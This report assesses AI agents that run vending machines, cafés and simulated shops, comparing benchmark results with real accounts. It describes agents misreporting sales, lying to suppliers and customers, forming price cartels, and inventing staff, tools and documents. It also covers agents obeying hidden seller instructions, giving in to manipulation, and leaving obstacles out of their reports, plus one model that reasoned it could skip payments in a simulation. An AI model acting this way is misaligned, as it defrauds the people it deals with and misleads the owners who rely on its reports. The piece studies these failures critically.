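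| Agent | Orders in the AI-written summary | Orders in the accounts | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 40 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 0 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0, with no product ever on sale | 4 | $106 | $22 |

Three of the four order counts in the summary are wrong, probably because it repeated what the agents believed. Opus had misread a number on its screen, and o3 thought it had sold nothing. Opus had also been publishing advertisements disguised as news, including one that announced nine orders in an hour. The agents' own statements would have badly misled anyone who relied on them, as people often have to with Luna. Readers can find these errors because AI Digest published the accounts' totals as well as the story.

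All four shops made a profit, including the one run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that lost money as Claudius in phase one. This doesn't show that the agents understood pricing. Gemini spent a long time reporting a fault in Printful's "Continue" button, until a viewer explained that the website was stopping it from selling shirts for less than Printful charged to make them. Claudius had no such obstacle when it priced the metal cubes. The profits also leave out the cost of running the models, and at least one customer was a viewer of the project.

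AI Digest is also open about its editing. When it published an agent's own account of the contest, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, it noted that staff had made a few minor changes for clarity and added links.

AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised*, a later comparison of fundraising campaigns, shows how a developer could report an experiment whose conditions changed. Newer models raised less in 2026 than older ones had the year before. AI Digest published the set-ups for both years and pointed out that it had closed the chat to people, so viewers could no longer help the agents, and that an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty. Readers can therefore see that more than the models changed, though they still can't tell how much each change mattered.

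Few people will read weeks of published logs, so most will rely on a summary, and in this case the summary was wrong. A short table of totals that somebody has checked against the accounts would serve most readers better than thousands of pages of transcript, though researchers need the transcript to find out why the totals came out as they did.

### "I don't actually think humans can do much better"

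Petersson said this in June 2026 about the agent running the machine in Anthropic's office. To check it, an outsider would need recent results from that machine and results from a person running a similar machine. Lichtenberg's article on the summit includes neither, and Anthropic's most recent report on the office shops was six months old by then.

That report doesn't fit very well with Petersson's account, which implied that the machine had become boringly successful by late 2025. In December, Anthropic joked that a cynic might question the foreign expansion of a business that "cannot yet reliably make a profit on even the most in-demand items". But it agreed with him that the shop had become surprisingly normal to the staff. The machine may have improved a great deal in the following months, but the companies have published no figures that show it.

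The closest human comparison is from the Vending-Bench simulation, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average finished with far more money than the one person who tried it. This gives his claim some support. But one beginner's result doesn't show how an experienced shopkeeper would do, and the simulated customers didn't forge documents or ask for free goods.

Petersson could also be right because of the shop's limits more than the agent's skill. An office fridge sells a small range of goods to a fixed group of people, so even an excellent shopkeeper might not earn much more than an adequate one. Anthropic could settle the matter by giving one of its machines to an experienced vending operator for a few months and publishing both sets of accounts, including the operator's wages and the cost of running Claude.

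## Whether the same failures appear outside the shops

No experienced vending operator has yet run one of Anthropic's machines for comparison, so outsiders have to check the shops' results against other kinds of test. A finding is more credible when it recurs in tests with different weaknesses and authors.

Suppose a test has a 30% chance of producing a certain failure through a quirk of its own, even though agents generally are not prone to that failure. Three tests with unrelated quirks would all produce the failure only about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the three tests share one quirk, they will all produce the failure 30% of the time, so seeing it in all three is no stronger evidence than seeing it in one.

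Four findings from the shops are worth checking outside them. Agents gave in to pressure and false claims of authority, invented facts and commitments, and lost track of things over long periods. They also did better with newer models and set procedures.

### How Vending-Bench works

In the original Vending-Bench, an agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots, and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a real search engine and emails them, and another model, GPT-4o, writes their replies using real information about each company. A helper agent acts as the worker who fills the machine and collects the cash. A formula stands in for the customers. GPT-4o gives each product a usual price, normal sales and a sensitivity to price, and the program adjusts each day's sales for the weather, the season and the range of goods on offer.

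Backlund and Petersson ran each of nine models five times, which nobody can do with a real shop. The repeats show how much results vary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, about $2,200, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in the worst one. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $906.86 and increased its net worth in four of its five runs.

The one human player finished with $844, more than any model had in its worst run. The player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt in any number of attempts. That is plausible, but it is one person's opinion of their own ability, and each model had five runs in which to do badly.

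### Simulated profits and real losses

In a simulation described in a paper released in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money on average. Within a couple of months, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was running Anthropic's office shop at a loss. A forecast for the shop based on the simulation would have wrongly predicted a profit.

Part of the simulated profit was unsold stock, which the scoring valued at its wholesale price. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than its starting $500. In its run with the highest net worth, Claude kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from its storeroom.

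The customers explain more of the gap. The simulation used a formula in place of people who could ask for discount codes or start a craze for tungsten cubes, so it left out the situations in which Claudius lost most of its money. It did reveal some problems with pricing. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items against the human player's 344, but charged so little that it finished with only $582.33.

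Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder and more realistic. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, reliable wholesalers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515.

The simulation's costs are still far below a shop's. The simulated machine pays $730 a year for its location, while Andon Market pays $90,000 a year in rent. Astra's annual profit of about $15,000 would cover that rent for two months. GPT-5.5 finished its simulated year with an average of $7,524, but when it ran the Stockholm café in June, most of the menu was unavailable. Unlike the simulated machine, the café has baristas to pay and sells food such as cinnamon buns, which don't keep for months as crisps do.

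Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. That is roughly four times Astra's score and nearly six times the best model's score in June, about $10,900, when Petersson made his remark about humans. He was talking about a real office fridge, not the simulation, and the $63,000 is an estimate rather than a human player's score. Still, his own company's benchmark does not support the idea that agents have nearly caught up with the best human shopkeepers.

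### Higher balances and harder bargaining

Vending-Bench 2 instructs the agent to maximise its profits and bank balance, the only things that will count. Claude Opus 4.6 took this further than Andon Labs expected. It averaged about $8,018, roughly 46% more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model was "highly motivated to win" and that it colluded on prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and lied to customers about refunds. In one case it offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered.

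This is almost the opposite of what happened in the office, where Seymour Cash gave refunds too readily. Futurism compared the simulated result with the newsroom's losses and called it a major improvement. Opus 4.6 did make more money, but nobody in the simulation spent hours arguing with it or forged board minutes, as people in the newsroom did.

The table gives average balances from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), along with the conduct the company reported. Some of that conduct occurred in the "arena", a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location.

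| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
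| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed price cartels, lied about refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Astra made the most money without lying, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score. Conduct also doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next, since GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers.

Models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one clear case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts.

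It is less clear whether the same models would behave this way with real suppliers, because some can tell they are in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 out of 12 runs, compared with 4 out of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly warns that such results do not prove a model would act the same way in a live business. An agent that believes nobody is real may behave worse than it would in a real shop, but an agent in a real shop deals with strangers through text and could also assume they are not real.

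The simulation is also not independent of the shops. Andon Labs built both, and it used lessons from its vending machines to design the simulation's second version. The imaginary employer in the instructions is called Vendings and Stuff, the name that Claudius chose for its business at Anthropic. If Andon Labs overlooked a problem in one kind of test, it probably overlooked it in the other.

Other researchers have now built business simulations. *AutoVend* (2026), itself a vending benchmark, lists five by other authors, including a supermarket, a cross-border shop and a group of online stores that share a warehouse. *CEO-Bench* (2026) is another long-running test. Different authors are unlikely to make the same programming mistakes, but these simulations mostly judge an agent by the money it accumulates, as Vending-Bench does. *AutoVend* points out that a final total does little to explain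 why an agent succeeded or failed. Agreement between the totals would therefore be better evidence about earnings than about a particular failure.

### Pressure and false authority

Customers were manipulating commercial chatbots before Claudius existed. In December 2023 a technology entrepreneur, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with whatever the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then offered $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe. The chatbot accepted, but the dealership did not hand over a car. Anthropic's staff later got Claudius to end its messages with a sign-off they chose, and an agent in one of Andon Labs' machines agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

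The dealership's bot had a different owner and a different model, and Andon Labs was not involved, so the resemblance strengthens the finding. However, the bot was only a website assistant and could not complete a sale. The incident shows that the weakness was not limited to the shops, but it can't show how common the weakness was, since people share such conversations because they are funny.

Microsoft Research studied the problem in a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. The agents search, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. The researchers gave some businesses dishonest tactics, such as fake credentials and messages with hidden instructions for the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them. GPT-4o and two small open models readily followed the hidden instructions and sent their payments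 to the dishonest businesses. The models also tended to take the first offer they received, so sellers gained more from speed than from quality.

Sonnet 4 is also the model that sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 while running one of Andon Labs' office machines. Differences between the tests may explain this. Buying a meal or hiring a tradesman is a short transaction with a clear aim. The office agent called its customers "brother" and, at a customer's request, put trust scores in every message. Andon Labs thought it was pursuing those scores more than profit. A model can apparently spot a dishonest seller and still give in to a friendly customer. An experiment could test whether familiarity matters by having the same customer make the same request on the first day and after a month of friendly messages.

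For agents that shop for people, the Microsoft result matters more than anything that happened to Claudius. Claudius's mistakes cost the shop money, but a purchasing agent that obeys a seller's hidden instructions spends its user's money. The user may never find out, because the agent also reports what it bought.

Newer models still have the problem. A post collected on Backlist says that the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tested behaviour, lists weakness against adversarial agents among the model's failings. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted them before release, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is indirect evidence about discounts, since people usually use jailbreaks to get forbidden information, but it does show that resistance to pressure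 can fall as general ability rises.

Giving in to pressure is the best supported of the four findings because it appears in shops, in a controlled market and on an ordinary company's website, with models from several developers. How often it happens varies so much between models and situations that no rate from the shops can be applied to another business.

### Invented facts and promises

Agents running on OpenAI models also invented things in the same network of office machines, so fabrications like Claudius's made-up payment account were not peculiar to one Claude model. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to use a program that filled an Amazon shopping basket for a person to approve. The program did not exist, but when Backlund asked for details, the agent gave a name for it and a list of its settings.

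A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, also made up people and documents. When asked who made sure prices were fair, it described a pricing team and named its four members, all fictitious. When asked for the latest safety inspection report, which nobody had written, it gave a link, an inspection date and a note that minor wear on the cabinet's hinges had been repaired. In nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found, the agent made something up to satisfy whoever was asking.

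Ordinary businesses have had the same problems with AI. In April 2025 a support bot for the code editor Cursor told customers who had been logged out that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule, and its co-founder apologised. Nobody had tried to trick the bot, so the case is closer to normal trade than most of what happened in the newsroom.

A Canadian case is good evidence that a company can't escape a promise by blaming its software for the mistake. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline did not allow. The airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The case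 is weak evidence about today's models, because the conversation took place in November 2022 and the chatbot may not have been a language model at all. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

The latest models still give misleading accounts of their work, at least in their developer's tests. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on a task. Leaving out a problem is different from inventing a pricing team, but it would mislead a shop owner in the same way. Vendo falsely noted that it had obtained items for Fortune's summit, and failing to mention that the items were missing would have been just as harmful.

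Made-up information therefore recurs with several models and in businesses unconnected to Andon Labs. These cases can't show whether it is becoming rarer, because nobody counted the correct answers the same bots gave.

### Losing track over long periods

The first Vending-Bench tested this, and every model had runs that went wrong, usually because of a minor misunderstanding about delivery times. The agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and told its helper to fill the machine that morning. Sometimes the goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have waited or checked again, but many of the agents treated the error as a sign of a serious problem and tried to fix something that wasn't broken.

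Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had kept its money. It wrote every day, shortening its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing the tools it meant to use without using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar breakdown after it noticed the date on an old email.

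These were models from 2024 and early 2025. The best performers on Vending-Bench 2 use their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs sees no decline in their performance. A run can involve 6,000 messages, three times as many as the first version allowed. The leading models have therefore largely overcome the problem in this simulation.

The high-street businesses were still losing track of information in the summer of 2026. Luna mislaid its own staff handbook, and Mona forgot old orders once they had dropped out of its context window. Neither agent ran on the model that led in September, so a better model might have coped. But running a café also differs from running a vending machine, where the agent has one storeroom and a few suppliers and can check its stock at any time. A café manager has to remember what she told a barista last week, and can't look it up unless somebody wrote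 it down.

This finding therefore holds for older models in simulation and for agents in real businesses, but not for the best recent models in a simulated vending business. The simulation and the high-street evidence both come largely from Andon Labs. The main observation from outside Andon Labs is Fortune's experience with Vendo, an agent that lost track within days and lost orders when dozens of requests arrived at once.

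### Newer models and set procedures

Newer models do much better in simulation. Andon Labs fits a line through the best scores on Vending-Bench 2 and finds that they have risen by $822 a month. Project Deal found that a stronger model had an advantage in a different kind of trade, though the company that makes the model ran the test. The improvement in the office shop fits this pattern.

The line follows the record-holding models, however, and a new release often does worse than the model it replaces. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, and Fable 5 scored below Opus 4.7 in June. Luna was already running on Fable 5 when it overlooked the 91-minute delay in July. The founders had planned to give Luna each better model as it came out, but even by their own test, a newer model is not always better.

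The price of the model matters too. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting those fees cuts Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. Fees can matter even more in a business with little trade. On many days, the Stockholm café's model cost at least as much as the café took in.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its index of general capability. This suggests caution about using the newest models as general employees, though writing and research have little in common with stocking a fridge, and models can be improving quickly and still fall short of a good employee. The result comes from an organisation that doesn't run the shops, and it supports Anthropic's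 distinction between a capable agent and a robust one.

There is much less outside evidence about set procedures. In its best run on the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the same routine throughout, checking its balance, writing up the day's results, ordering goods when it thought they were needed and asking its helper what it had done. o3-mini spent long spells just waiting for the next day, and its net worth stopped growing. This suggests that routine helps, but Claude adopted its routine on its own, so whatever made it a better shopkeeper may also have made it more methodical.

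Providing tools was not enough, since Claude wrote long daily summaries in its notes and never reread them. Vending-Bench 2 added better tools for notes and reminders, but it also changed the suppliers, the scoring and the length of the run, so its results can't show whether those tools helped.

Researchers could test a fix for the common delivery mistake by running one of the older models 20 times with its original instructions and 20 times with a rule that it must not restock until an email confirms that the goods have arrived. If the rule prevented most of the breakdowns, that would support Anthropic's view that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of its most useful changes. That view now rests mainly on the office shop, where many other things changed too.

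### Why results about ability expire first

Most of the published results from the shops come from models between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which were well behind the best available by December 2026. Opus 4.6, a larger model from the same generation as Sonnet 4.6, finished its simulated year with about half as much money as GPT-6 Astra. At $822 for each month behind, a model a year behind the leaders would earn nearly $10,000 less than they do. A finding that agents can't do something therefore applies only to the models tested, though evidence that an agent can do a task stays valid as models improve.

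Flaws in the set-up last longer because a better model does not fix them. The MacBook fraud worked because the software showed the agent only the name on each Slack account, so two accounts with the same name looked identical. GPT-6 Astra would have received the same ambiguous text as Sonnet 4. It might have refused to sell a laptop for $5, but it could not have told from the name alone who was writing. An engineer can fix this flaw by adding an account number, but it can reappear in any new business whose builders make the same mistake.

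An owner is at risk if the agent has no sensors in its machine and must believe whatever people tell it about the stock, or if it can set every price to zero without asking anybody. A more intelligent agent may be more suspicious, but the owner is still at risk because a single argument that persuades it is enough.

An agent's conduct changes less predictably than its ability when its model is replaced. A business that chose OpenAI's models in the spring of 2026 because GPT-5.5 was honest with suppliers would have found that GPT-6 Sol behaved differently in September. One that avoided Claude because Opus 5 joined cartels would have found that Opus 5.5 refused to. Andon Labs saw each of these changes from one model to the next, so owners need to retest an agent's honesty whenever they change its model, even if the new one earns more.
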